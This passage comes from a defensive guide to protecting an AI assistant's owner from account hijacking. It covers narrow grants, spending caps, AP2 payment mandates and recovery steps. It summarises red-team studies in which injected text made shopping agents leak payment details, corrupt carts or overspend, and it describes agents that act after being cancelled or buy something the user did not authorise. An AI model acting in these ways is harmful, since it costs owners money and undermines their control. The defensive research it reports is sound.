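The second agent keeps only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and it is bound by every ban in either. Its permissions therefore cannot grow.

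Muruaga tested this by assuming the attacker already controlled the model. The software inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate step in 609 pairings of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests.

| Type of attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
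| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Altering things, such as scheduled payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Progent, an older tool that checks each action against a written policy, also stopped every attempt to send data out when Muruaga ran it on the same tests. Hand-written rules outside the model seem to work well against this kind of attack, whichever tool enforces them.

The rules have to be complete. In another set of tests, the gateway stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed a single banned pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. Even with the gateway, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one permitted action succeeded. The gateway checks whether an agent may send money, but not whether the amount makes sense.

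The gateway also keeps no information between sessions, so an attacker can read a document in one session and send it out in the next. An attacker who has taken over Ruth's account can start as many sessions as they like. They would also declare each session's purpose, and in Muruaga's design a declared purpose can lift some of the bans.

Banning the combination wouldn't protect Ruth's photo account. The thief can click "forgot password" on their own computer and use the assistant only to read the reset email, so the gateway wouldn't detect anything unusual. The protection has to limit what the assistant can read. A mail provider could block agents' tokens from reading login codes and reset links. Ruth can get much the same result by giving the assistant its own mailbox, forwarding only the mail it needs, and never using that address to recover another account.

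### Stopping a thief from widening the grant

The measures described so far limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. But a thief who has taken over Ruth's assistant account can request a token with broader permissions. If the thief can also approve the request, the narrow grant delays them by only a minute.

The remedy is step-up authentication, which requires fresh proof of identity before a sensitive action, even from someone already logged in. It should apply whenever someone widens a grant by adding an action or recipient, raising an amount or extending an expiry date. Narrowing a grant needs no such check, since a thief gains little from it and the owner may be in a hurry.

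Ordinary OAuth already provides some of this. To connect Ruth's mailbox with wider permissions, the thief has to approve them on the mail provider's page, which normally requires her mail login. But if the assistant's cloud browser is still signed in to that provider, the thief may be able to approve the request from there with one click. The provider should therefore ask for new proof of identity instead of relying on the existing session.

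What counts as proof depends on what the agent can reach:

- A confirmation in the chat is useless, because the thief is the one chatting.
- A code sent by email fails if the assistant reads that mailbox, and a code sent by text fails if it reads her messages.
- A password fails if the agent can use her saved passwords or an infostealer has copied them.
- A passkey on her phone that needs her fingerprint works, provided that the agent can't use it through a password manager.

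The thief must not be able to register a new passkey either. In Yu and colleagues' design, adding one requires approval with an existing passkey. The approval screen also has to show exactly what Ruth is agreeing to, on a device the attacker doesn't control. If malware on her laptop can alter the screen, she might approve a transfer to a mule while the screen shows the builder's name. Approving on her phone avoids this unless the phone is infected too.

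Step-up authentication doesn't affect what the existing grants already allow. A thief in Ruth's account can still use those in full, which is why they have to be narrow to begin with. The defence works differently against each way in:

| Way in | What narrow grants prevent | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant account | Anything outside the grants, if widening them needs step-up authentication | Use every existing grant up to its limits |
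| The owner's device | Use of a copied token elsewhere, if a chip holds the key | Direct the agent while the malware is running |
| A company that stores tokens | Large losses from any one token | Use many owners' tokens within their limits, if the keys were stored with them |
| Prompt injection | Actions outside the grants | Misuse a permitted action, such as sending the builder a false message |

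### What narrow grants cost

Tight permissions stop some legitimate work. Muruaga measured how often an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed its user's task in 949 AgentDojo cases, with and without the gateway. The strict version of the gateway refused every action that needed approval. In the other version, a simulated person approved those actions.

| Setting | No gateway | Strict | With approvals |
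|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack, a workplace chat service | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all the cases, the strict version lowered the completion rate by 13.9 percentage points and the version with approvals by 8.6. In banking, the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks under the strict rules, and many owners would find that annoying enough to loosen the rules. These tests used invented companies and accounts, so the drop in completed tasks in a real household could be larger or smaller.

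A simulated person also never tires of approving requests, whereas South and colleagues warn that real people can develop "prompt fatigue" and grant requests without reading them when there are too many. If Ruth approves 30 requests a day with her fingerprint, she will probably approve the thief's request too. It makes sense to save step-up authentication for wider grants and serious actions, and to let routine actions run within narrow standing limits.

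Nobody yet knows a good way to set those limits in advance. If Ruth asks why the builder's bill went up, the assistant may need her mail, her bank statement or her text messages, and can't tell which until it starts looking. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving the agent limited access to explore first, then asking the owner to approve whatever else its plan requires. They also point out that an agent may choose a plan that requires more access than the task does, such as sending a whole set of records to an outside service when it could have processed a few of them locally.

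Zhou and Zhang list several other unsolved problems. A tool can start sending data to another company without changing its name or the information it asks for, so a grant that was safe when it was made may later become unsafe. An approval to send a report to one person can lose that limit when an agent summarises the approval for another agent. Services also differ in whether they can cancel a request, recognise a repeated one or report whether it went through, which makes shared limits hard to enforce across services. Researchers also lack good tests for permissions that an agent holds but never uses, which a thief would look for.

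### Judging whether a grant is narrow enough

Ruth can judge a grant by assuming that a thief already has the token, along with anything stored beside it, and answering these questions:

1. What is the most harmful single request the service would accept? If nobody can say who the recipient could be or how large the amount, she should treat both as unlimited.
2. How many such requests could the thief make before the token expires, counting any refresh token?
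3. Would the token work from another computer?
4. Could the thief use what it returns, such as a reset link, to get into something else?
5. Who can widen the grant, and could someone logged in to her assistant account provide the proof?
6. Does the service enforce the limits, or only the assistant?

She can test the last one herself. If the assistant is supposed to email only the builder, she can ask it to email a second address of her own and approve any prompt it shows. If the message arrives, the mail provider isn't enforcing the limit, and a thief with the token could write to anyone.

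A grant is adequate if Ruth could bear the worst result that these answers allow, and if a thief in her assistant account couldn't change those answers. The one-time token for the builder's invoice passes easily. A token that can read her whole mailbox fails on the fourth question, even if it can't send messages, because many of her other accounts accept an emailed reset link as proof of her identity.

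## Setting limits on spending and sending

A spending limit reduces what a thief in Ruth's assistant account can take before she notices, provided that the thief can't raise it.

### Keeping the limit out of the thief's reach

The easiest way for Ruth to set a limit is to tell the assistant, but a thief using her account can change the limit the same way. A cap in the assistant's settings is no better if anyone logged in can change it.

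An agent can disobey its user even when no one has taken over the account. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. If the agent has a token that permits purchases and orders the shirt anyway, the shop completes the sale because it never received the instruction, which stayed in the systems of the agent's maker.

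Whoever moves the money, such as the bank or card issuer, should therefore enforce the limit. That works only if the bank can tell the agent from its owner. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* explains that an agent using a customer's phone, internet address and login looks to the bank like the customer. Chris Ward, who heads enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that Truist's systems would distinguish their activity from his own. A bank that can't tell them apart has to apply the same limit to the agent and the customer, and Ruth wouldn't accept a $200 daily limit on her own purchases.

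She can avoid the problem by giving the assistant its own card or account, with its own limit. Card networks are also starting to treat agents separately. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, lets approved agents make card payments.

Ruth also has to keep the assistant's browser signed out of the card issuer's website, where a thief might be able to raise the limit.

### Comparing the kinds of limit

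Suppose the assistant can charge a credit card with $5,000 of unused credit. The most a thief could charge depends on the limit and on how long Ruth takes to notice:

| Limit | Noticed after 2 days | Noticed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $200 per purchase | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $200 a day | $400 | $5,000 |
| $200 a day and $600 in any 30 days | $400 | $600 |
| A separate card holding $300 | $300 | $300 |

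A cap per purchase does little by itself, because a thief can make 25 purchases of $200 in an afternoon. A daily cap gives the account owner time to notice, but only a total cap limits the loss if the owner never looks.

If a $200 daily cap resets at midnight, a thief can spend $200 at 11:55 p.m. and another $200 ten minutes later. Over 48 hours, the thief could use three daily allowances and take $600. A cap on total spending in any 24-hour period prevents this.

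A separately funded account is the simplest way to cap total losses, since the thief can't take more than the account holds. The cap only works if the account can't refill automatically from Ruth's main account or go into overdraft. Robinhood, a US brokerage, offers something similar for agents that trade. According to American Banker, the money sits in a separate account, and customers can set hard spending limits and shut the agent off with one tap. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the risk of whatever the agent orders.

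Meta's Muse pays through Stripe's payment service Link, which issues a single-use card number for each purchase, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). A thief who copies one of these numbers can't use it again. But a thief logged in as the owner could ask Muse to buy something else, and Link would presumably issue another number, so the owner would still need a cap on total spending.

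For bank transfers, the most useful limit is a list of approved payees, since a thief gains little by paying Ruth's landlord. The bank should treat a change to an existing payee's account number as a new payee. Ruth should also leave her own accounts off the list if the assistant can spend from them, because the thief could otherwise move money from a protected account to an unprotected one.

A list of approved shops gives less protection, because a thief can order phones from Ruth's usual electronics shop and have them delivered somewhere else. A new delivery address therefore needs the same treatment as a new payee.

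Approving a payee can also raise the total that an agent can spend. In Dakota's payment software, each payee has a separate budget unless the owner sets an overall ceiling, so without a ceiling, adding a payee would raise the total even if the owner left every existing budget unchanged. Dakota requires an overall ceiling before it accepts a new payee, and it applies the same rule when an owner replaces one payee with another. Owners can always remove payees.

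### The household with caps

Without caps, the thief in Ruth's household could take $13,000, and she would never recover $4,500 of it. Suppose instead that her card issuer limits the assistant to $200 a day and her bank refuses any transfer from the assistant to a new payee. She again fails to notice the takeover for two days.

| Power | Thief takes | Share recovered | Ruth never gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
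| Credit card | $400 | 90% | $40 |
| Bank transfers to new payees | $0 | | $0 |
| Total | $400 | | $40 |

The payee rule provides most of the protection, because transfers accounted for $4,000 of the $4,500. It is slightly less convenient for Ruth, since she has to pay new people herself.

The daily cap protects Ruth less if she is away for a month. At $200 a day, the thief would use up the whole $5,000 of credit on the 25th day. Ruth would lose $500 after refunds, the same as with no cap, and might have more trouble getting refunds for the oldest charges. Adding a total cap of $600 in any 30 days would reduce her loss to $60.

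She also needs alerts from the card issuer, sent to an app on her phone because a thief who controls the assistant could delete them from her mailbox. If the assistant shops a lot, alerts for every purchase soon become easy to ignore. An alert when the month's spending passes $300 would be rarer and more informative.

### Stealing in small amounts

A patient thief might try to stay under both the cap and Ruth's attention by making many small purchases. Florêncio and Herley considered this for bank transfers and thought it unlikely to work. In their example, a thief wants $10,000 and takes it in 1,000 transfers of $10. If p is the chance that the owner notices any one transfer, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. For even odds of success, the thief needs

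**(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ > 0.5, so p < 0.0007**

The chance of the owner missing each transfer would have to be more than 99.93%. Florêncio and Herley concluded that large transfers were the better approach.

Smaller targets are easier to reach. The thief needs p to be below about 1.7% to take $400 from Ruth in 40 purchases of $10, but below 0.14% to take the full $5,000 in 500 purchases.

A thief may also settle for less than the full amount. If Ruth has a 1% chance of noticing each $10 purchase, an average of 99 purchases, totaling $990, go through before she notices one. The thief keeps that money if no one can reverse the payments.

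The formula also assumes that she has the same chance of noticing each purchase, independently of the others. In practice, someone who reads every statement will probably find all the purchases at once, and someone who never reads them will miss all 500.

Agents may make small thefts harder to notice. Ruth would once have questioned a $10 charge from a shop she had never heard of. If her assistant makes 20 purchases a month and chooses the shops itself, she may assume that the charge was one of them. This is an inference that Florêncio and Herley's paper doesn't test. They assumed that few people would fail to notice a $1,000 transaction, and they wrote before anyone had an assistant that shopped. If the inference is right, the owners whose assistants buy the most also most need a cap on total spending, because it limits their losses even if they don't notice a theft.

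### Making increases slow and reductions immediate

Ruth and a thief who has taken over her account will both sometimes want to raise a limit. Requiring fresh proof of identity should stop most thieves, but some will have stolen what she uses to prove her identity or tricked her into providing the proof. Delaying the increase gives her another chance to stop them.

The delay has to be longer than the time she usually takes to notice. Suppose a thief asks to raise the card's daily cap from $200 to $5,000, and Ruth notices after two days:

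- If the increase takes effect immediately, the thief takes $5,000.
- If it takes effect after 24 hours, the thief takes $200 on the first day and the remaining $4,800 on the second.
- If it takes effect after three days, the thief takes $400.

The card issuer should alert her as soon as the request arrives and let her cancel it with one tap. The same delay should apply to any other change that would let the thief take more, such as adding a payee or delivery address, or redirecting the alerts. It must also apply to a request to shorten the delay.

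Reductions to a limit should take effect at once, so that Ruth can stop her assistant's spending as soon as something looks wrong. A thief could abuse this by cutting the limit to zero, and she would then have to wait three days to restore it. That is a minor inconvenience compared with being unable to stop the spending immediately. She can still pay for urgent things with her own card, because the limits apply only to the assistant.

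### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

A card issuer can cap an amount, but it doesn't know what Ruth wanted to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an owner sign more detailed limits that shops and payment companies can check. Google introduced version 0.2, which added payments made while the owner is absent, and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the contribution to April 28, 2026. A FIDO working group will develop AP2 together with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework, which Google helped develop, according to Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer.

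AP2 is built on mandates, which are signed records of what the owner has authorised. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be open, which sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet, or closed, which approves one particular cart.

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out both ways of buying. Suppose Ruth wants a dishwasher for up to $600 from either of two shops, and she wants the assistant to buy it when one comes into stock, even if she is asleep:

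1. The assistant drafts an open Checkout Mandate with the acceptable models and shops, and an open Payment Mandate with the $600 limit and the card to use.
2. A separate screen, the "trusted surface", shows Ruth both drafts. It must not run on a language model. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. The signed mandates include the assistant's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them.
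3. Ruth leaves. The assistant finds a dishwasher for $580, and the shop signs the cart.
4. The assistant fills in closed mandates for that cart and signs them with its own key. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the cart, so nobody can attach them to a different one.
5. The assistant sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds her card details. It checks the purchase against her limits and issues a payment token.
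6. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop checks them and asks its payment processor to take the money. Signed receipts go back to the assistant.

If Ruth stays to finish the purchase, she needs no open mandates, because she sees the final cart on the trusted surface and approves the closed mandates herself. A shop can turn an unattended purchase into an attended one by returning an error that brings her back to approve it.

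AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the checking among several companies:

| Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|
| The shop | The cart is the one it signed, and it meets the limits on shops and items |
| The credential provider and, where involved, the card network | The payment meets the limits on amount, payee and dates |
| The shop's payment processor | The payment token belongs to this cart |

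They must run these checks in ordinary program code, even if they use language models elsewhere. This matters because AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection. It treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the signed limits to cap the loss.

The available limits are close to the ones Ruth needs. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a range for each purchase, a total budget, approved payees, allowed dates, and how often the agent may pay. The sample mandate allows up to $200 at one shop and expires after an hour. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds limits on shops and items. None of them covers the delivery address, but the protocol lets companies define new limits.

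A total budget, like a single-use token, works only if somebody keeps count. AP2's protection against repeated use of a one-off mandate is weaker because it relies on the agent, which must wait for a receipt showing that a purchase failed before trying another with the same mandate. An agent under a thief's control may not wait. AP2 allows payment companies to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require it, so Ruth would want a credential provider that rejects them.

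Small mistakes in the software could also change a limit. AP2 defines the maximum for each purchase in whole cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that confused cents with dollars would get the limit wrong by a factor of 100.

### Attacks on the protocol

Early tests showed that a valid mandate can approve the wrong purchase. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) attacked a shopping agent built on AP2 and got it to rank their chosen product first in all ten trials. In two of ten other trials, the agent exposed another customer's data. Every signature remained valid because the attacks changed the agent's decisions before anyone signed.

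The broadest study of version 0.2 appeared in August 2026. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, listed 48 threats and rated eight of them high in at least one of five ways of setting up the protocol. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight. Several of the eight affect spending limits directly:

- Misleading information from a shop can lead the agent to draft a looser mandate than the owner asked for.
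- An attacker can alter unsigned risk data that payment companies use when deciding whether to ask for more proof of identity.
- A mismatch between two agents' software can turn off AP2's checks without anyone noticing.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera costing no more than $50. The agent drafted a mandate that allowed up to $80 and named no payee, and the user approved it after reading an explanation that the shop had influenced. The shop then charged $80. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum, warn the user when a mandate doesn't restrict the payee, and reject any maximum above the user's original limit.

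The ratings are a poor guide to what a thief with stolen credentials could do. Each score averages the ordinary severity of an attack with a measure of how much an AI agent's features make it worse. Reusing a mandate scored 8.9 out of 10 for ordinary severity, against 8.3 for feeding the agent misleading information. But the final score for reusing a mandate was 6.3 or 6.7, which counts as medium, while misleading information got 7.2, which counts as high. Theft of a signing key is among the 48 threats but not the eight, even though it could cost an owner more than any misleading product description.

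In September 2026, Louck, Dvir and Stulman tested attacks and a defence in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They put misleading text in product listings and ran AP2's sample shopping agent on inexpensive Gemini models. The agent looked up another person's payment details in 90% of trials and produced a corrupted cart in 56%. In 73.3%, it recommended a more expensive product because of a false claim, for example that the cheaper one was no longer available.

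These rates come from the most effective wording the researchers found. In the first of three rounds, the attack on payment details succeeded only 32% of the time. Success also depended on the model, with the false claims working in 23% to 73% of trials across 17 Google models but in only 1.2% with Claude Opus 5.

The paper's defence, A-VIP, ties each request for payment details to the person who is logged in, and checks the cart against the products and prices the agent displayed. It blocked the first two kinds of attack without rejecting any legitimate purchases. It can't detect a wrong choice between two genuine products, so it asks the owner to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive one. This confirmation step flagged all 68 manipulated purchases in the test.

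The same study provides good evidence that AP2's ordinary limits work when somebody sets them. Louck and colleagues applied the limits to purchases that their attacks had corrupted:

| Corruption | Limit tested | Purchases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to the attacker | List of approved payees | 634 of 634 |
| Price raised | Maximum set at the requested price | 534 of 534 |
| Unwanted item added, total unchanged | Maximum set at the requested price | 0 of 597 |

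AP2's sample agent for attended purchases left the list of limits empty, and the software treats an empty list as having no violations. A company that copied the sample would get validly signed mandates with no spending limits. Anyone reviewing such a product should ask for a real mandate and check which limits it contains.

A-VIP protects an honest owner dealing with a dishonest shop. Louck and colleagues assume the owner and the agent are honest, which isn't true when a thief gives the orders. Payee lists and maximum amounts are more useful to Ruth because they apply no matter who gives the orders.

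### What a mandate proves after a theft

A valid signature proves only that somebody used the key, as Aviv and colleagues point out. It doesn't prove that the key's owner approved the purchase. What a thief can do with AP2 depends on what the thief has:

| What the thief has | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| A copy of an open mandate | Nothing, without the assistant's private key |
| An open mandate and the assistant's private key | Buy anything within the mandate's limits |
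| Ruth's assistant account | Tell the assistant to use her open mandates, and request new ones |
| Ruth's own signing key | Sign new mandates with any limits |

With access to Ruth's assistant account, the thief could have the dishwasher sent to another address, unless the shop or a custom limit prevents it. The thief can't sign a new mandate if signing requires Ruth's fingerprint on her own phone. But AP2 also allows the company that runs the assistant to sign with its own key on the owner's behalf. If that company accepts an ordinary login as proof of identity, the thief can get a validly signed new mandate for any amount the company allows.

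Ruth should therefore keep her signing key in her phone's security chip and set open mandates to expire quickly. Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, written for the previous version of the protocol, recommends hardware protection for keys. AP2 itself recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the job.

Mandates also limit only the purchases that use them. If the assistant can pay with a saved card on a shop's website, a thief can bypass AP2, so Ruth still needs her card issuer's cap.

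### Approvals that a thief can't give

Some actions are too unusual for a standing limit, so the owner has to approve them individually. Muse combines both methods. According to SiliconANGLE, Muse's Sentinel program lets an action through if an existing policy allows it. Otherwise, Sentinel notifies the user and asks for approval, and the agent can't override it.

Limits on spending and sending protect better against a hijacked agent than against a thief who is logged in as the owner. The thief can do anything the existing policies allow without triggering a notification, and can approve everything else if the approval requests appear on every device signed in to the account.

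An approval request must therefore go to a device the thief doesn't control. Ruth can test this by logging in to her assistant account on a second device and asking for a purchase above her limit. If she can approve it on that device, a thief could too. A request in her bank's app on her phone would be safer, because access to the assistant doesn't give the thief access to that app.

The request should include the delivery address and come from the bank or the trusted surface, because the agent might describe the purchase misleadingly. If Ruth gets a request she didn't expect, she should refuse it and assume someone else is directing the assistant.

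Prompt fatigue is a danger here too. Louck and colleagues measured how often their defence would interrupt an owner unnecessarily, using 24 legitimate requests in which the more expensive product was the right choice. The defence asked for confirmation in all 16 cases where the owner had given no budget, and in none of the eight where the owner had given one. A clear limit can therefore spare Ruth many confirmation requests.

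No people took part in those tests, so they measure how often the defence asks a question, not how carefully owners answer it. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the defence fails if owners approve automatically. Ruth is therefore safer if she sets limits that would protect her even if she approved something carelessly. For example, her card issuer could refuse any purchase above $500 by the assistant, even if she approves it. She can make larger purchases herself.

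### Limits on messages

The same reasoning applies to messages. A bank can often reverse a payment, but Ruth can't make her brother forget a message he has read, so it is more important to stop a message before it goes out.

A cap on recipients works like a daily spending cap. In the earlier example, a thief wrote to 200 of Ruth's contacts asking for $800 each, and 5% of them paid, for a total of $8,000. If the assistant could write to only ten people a day and Ruth noticed after two days, the thief would reach 20 people. At the same rate, one of them would pay, and the total would fall to $800.

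The thief would probably choose those 20 people carefully, so the real reduction would be smaller. A stricter cap on new recipients wouldn't protect her brother either, because she writes to him all the time. But the cap would make it harder for a thief to email her private documents to an outside address or contact strangers from her account.

Her family needs a different rule. The assistant should need approval for any message that asks for money, whoever the recipient is, and the approval request should go to Ruth's phone, as it does for a large payment. The rule should also cover messages that contain bank details, payment links or new phone numbers. Otherwise, the thief could write, "My phone broke, text me on this number," and ask for the money from there. Software that looks for such messages will miss some, so this rule is less reliable than a cap on the number of recipients.

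Delayed sending gives Ruth a chance to catch what the software misses. The mail service could hold the assistant's messages for an hour and show them on her phone, where she could cancel any of them. An hour won't help while she is asleep, so messages to new recipients could wait until she approves them. As with spending, she should be able to lengthen the delay immediately, but shortening it should take effect only after a wait.

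Mail services would have to build most of this, because a thief with a stolen mail token could bypass rules that only the assistant enforces. Until they do, Ruth can let the assistant send messages only from its own mailbox. She and her brother can also agree not to send money in response to a message until they have spoken on the phone, using a number they already had.

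## Cutting off access and recovering the account

Caps slow a thief down, but the thief keeps taking until somebody notices and cuts off the thief's access. When the account has an assistant, doing that takes more than a new password. The order of the steps also matters, because a thief who still has one credential can sometimes use it to get the others back.

### Noticing a thief

A hijacked account can look much like a normal one. Google researchers wrote in 2014 that hijackers search the inbox, set up filters and change recovery options, as ordinary users do (quoted in Slate, 2014). An assistant makes a hijacking harder to recognize because it works at odd hours and does many things its owner never sees.

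It is probably more reliable to compare records than to look for odd behaviour. The assistant's maker should record the requests the assistant received, with the device each came from, separately from the actions it took. Each connected service also has its own log of what it did for the assistant's token. Together, these records help to show who was in control:

| What is happening | Requests to the assistant | The assistant's actions | The service's log |
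|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is doing its job | From Ruth's device | Match her requests | Matches the assistant's record |
| A thief is in her assistant account | From a device she doesn't own | Match the thief's requests | Matches |
| Prompt injection | From Ruth's device | Go beyond her requests | Matches |
| A thief has copied the mail token | None | None | Shows actions the assistant never took |
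| Malware on her laptop is giving orders | From Ruth's device | Match requests she doesn't remember | Matches |

This works only if the service logs the agent separately from its owner. If the mail provider records everything under Ruth's name, a thief using a stolen token looks like Ruth reading her own mail. Neither the agent nor anyone who is merely logged in should be able to edit the records. A reviewer can test all this by asking the company to trace one email from the owner's request to the mail provider's log.

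Most owners will rely on alerts instead. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, covers people logging in to government systems. It requires a service to support at least two notification addresses per account. When someone recovers the account or adds a new way to log in, the service must notify all of these addresses, apart from most postal ones, and explain what to do if the owner didn't make the change. At least one of Ruth's addresses should be one the assistant can't read.

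A purchase Ruth doesn't recognise may only mean that her assistant chose an unfamiliar shop. But there are few innocent explanations for a search of her mail for "passport", a filter that deletes messages from her bank, or a new recovery phone number, so she should act on any of these without waiting for proof. NIST similarly reasons that failing to disable a stolen credential usually does more harm than disabling a good one by mistake.

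### The order of work

Ruth should work from a device that she is confident has no malware on it.

1. Pause the assistant and freeze its card in the bank's app. This takes a minute, and she can undo it if she was wrong.
2. Secure the mailbox that can reset her other passwords, and check her phone and laptop. Whoever reads that mailbox can reset any password she changes later.
3. Change the assistant's password and end every open session, including those in the assistant's browser.
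4. Revoke the assistant's access at each service that granted it, which stops the refresh tokens. Remove any connected app she doesn't recognise.
5. Replace the keys that don't appear on a list of connected apps, such as API keys and app-specific passwords, along with any password the thief could have read in her mail or chats.
6. Look for anything the thief left behind, such as mail filters, scheduled tasks, new payees and changes to the agent's memory.
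7. Ask the bank or card issuer to reverse payments.
8. Warn her contacts.
9. Restore the assistant's permissions one at a time.

The thief has to be locked out of the accounts before the later steps can be relied on. With a live session, the thief could reconnect Ruth's mailbox right after she disconnected it, read the new keys as she created them, or restore a filter she had deleted.

If money has already moved, however, Ruth should phone her bank right after the first step, because transfers get harder to recall by the hour and the time limit for reporting losses may have started. If the thief is writing to her brother, she should phone him early too. If someone is helping her, one of them can make the calls while the other works through the list.

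If the thief has locked her out of the assistant account, she can still freeze the card and revoke the assistant's access through Google and other connected services. The thief would still have her chat history, but few of her other accounts would remain connected to the assistant.

Before Ruth deletes anything in step 6, she should save a copy, because her bank may ask for evidence. She should take particular care with the mail settings. Dark Reading's *Google: Manual Account Hijacks Much More Dangerous Than Bot Takeovers* describes hijackers who set up a "doppelganger" account, with an address like the victim's, to divert replies from the victim's contacts. So when Ruth warns people, she should phone those a thief would ask for money and tell them to check the exact address on any recent message.

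Restoring permissions slowly helps her find anything she missed. If she reconnects only her calendar and strange events appear two days later, she can start by checking that connection. She should restore payment access last, with new tokens and, where the service allows it, narrower limits.

A company could combine most of the first four steps into one emergency button. As with spending limits, stopping the assistant should require less proof of identity than restarting it. NIST similarly lets someone report a stolen credential with one authentication factor, even when logging in requires two.

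### When the owner changes only the password

Suppose the thief had two hours in Ruth's assistant account and used the assistant to change her mail settings. Ruth notices a strange login, changes the assistant's password and goes to bed. Much of the thief's work survives:

| What the thief has or left | After the password change | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| An open session | Continues, unless the service ends old sessions | Logging out every device |
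| A new recovery address on the assistant account | Lets the thief reset Ruth's new password | Deleting the address |
| A copied refresh token for her calendar | Still works | Revoking access at the calendar service |
| A filter that hides her bank's emails | Still hides them | Deleting the filter |
| A task that runs whenever her bank writes | Still runs | Deleting the task |
| A false account number for the builder in the agent's memory | Waits for the next invoice | Correcting or erasing the memory |

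The recovery address is the worst of these because it gives the thief the whole account again. The false account number may do the most financial damage, since it can go unnoticed for weeks until Ruth herself asks the assistant to pay. A bank that accepts payments only to saved payees would still block that payment.

### Why a pause may not stop everything

An agent may continue work it has already begun. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancel and timeout controls in six open-source frameworks for building agents. None of the six stopped actions reliably. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before acting, one action could go ahead while another from the same step awaited a person's decision. Some actions also took effect after the software had reported the task cancelled.

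With live models running the agents, this fault appeared in 215 of 1,200 runs. It didn't appear on realistic customer-service tasks, because the models made changes one at a time, but injected text could trigger it reliably. Khan's tests left out hosted assistants, whose internal software outsiders can't examine, so the results don't show how well those assistants' pause buttons work.

A separate program that had to approve every action before it took effect blocked all the failures Khan measured and added about a millisecond to each action. Ruth's card issuer can similarly block the assistant's card payments, so she should freeze the card as well as pause the assistant.

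Several ways of stopping an agent can fail even when used together. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case that is easy to adapt to Ruth's assistant. Suppose the assistant has reserved a hotel room and sent the hotel's system a message to complete the booking. Ruth then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the app close. The hotel's system has already accepted the message, so it books the room anyway.

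In one set of tests, a previously scheduled action still took effect when the software only cancelled the task or only withdrew the underlying permission. The action did not take effect when the service also checked, at the moment of acting, whether the permission was still current. The researchers' system reports one of three results, in effect "stopped", "still active" or "can't tell", and never treats a timeout as success. A pause button should do the same, because an owner who is wrongly told that an action has stopped will not keep looking.

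An assistant may also have handed work to other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the observation that stopping an agent may require acting against each of these separately. The paper also describes NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments and links stopping them to revoking their credentials. Whenever an environment restarts, OpenShell issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones.

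The further an action has gone, the less revocation can prevent. Zhou and Zhang point out that it can block future reads, but it doesn't cancel a request the service has already received, and nothing can recall information from someone who has it. After pausing the assistant, Ruth should therefore check each service for pending orders, scheduled transfers and unsent messages, and cancel them there.

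### How long a revoked token keeps working

Revoking a token can take effect late, even when the owner has done everything right. Suppose Ruth's mail provider issues the assistant an access token at 2:00 p.m. that is valid for 60 minutes. The mail service checks only the expiry time and the provider's digital signature, both of which are in the token. A thief copies the token, and Ruth revokes the assistant's access at 2:05. The mail service will still accept the thief's copy until 3:00.

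The provider will issue no more tokens. But the copied token still has a correct signature and has not expired, so the mail service accepts it until 3:00, 55 minutes after she revoked it. If she had revoked it just after 2:00, it would have worked for almost the full 60 minutes. If owners revoke at random moments in a token's life, the average delay is 30 minutes.

The delay in cutting off access is long enough for a thief to copy a mailbox. A daily spending cap enforced by the card issuer would still apply during that time, so the thief could gain much more from reading the mail than from spending.

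According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), revoking a token that services check entirely offline is extremely hard or even impossible. Each remedy has a cost:

| Remedy | Longest a revoked token works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The service asks the issuer about every request | Almost no time | A delay on every request, and a choice between refusing and guessing when the issuer is down |
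| Tokens last five minutes | Five minutes | 12 times as many renewals as with hourly tokens |
| The issuer notifies services when it revokes a token | Seconds, if the notice arrives | Both companies must support the same system |
| Each token allows a fixed number of requests | Until the requests run out or the token expires | Someone must keep count, and long tasks need more tokens |

A company with a million assistants working around the clock would need 288 million renewals a day with five-minute tokens, compared with 24 million with one-hour tokens. A large company can afford that, but each renewal also makes the assistant wait.

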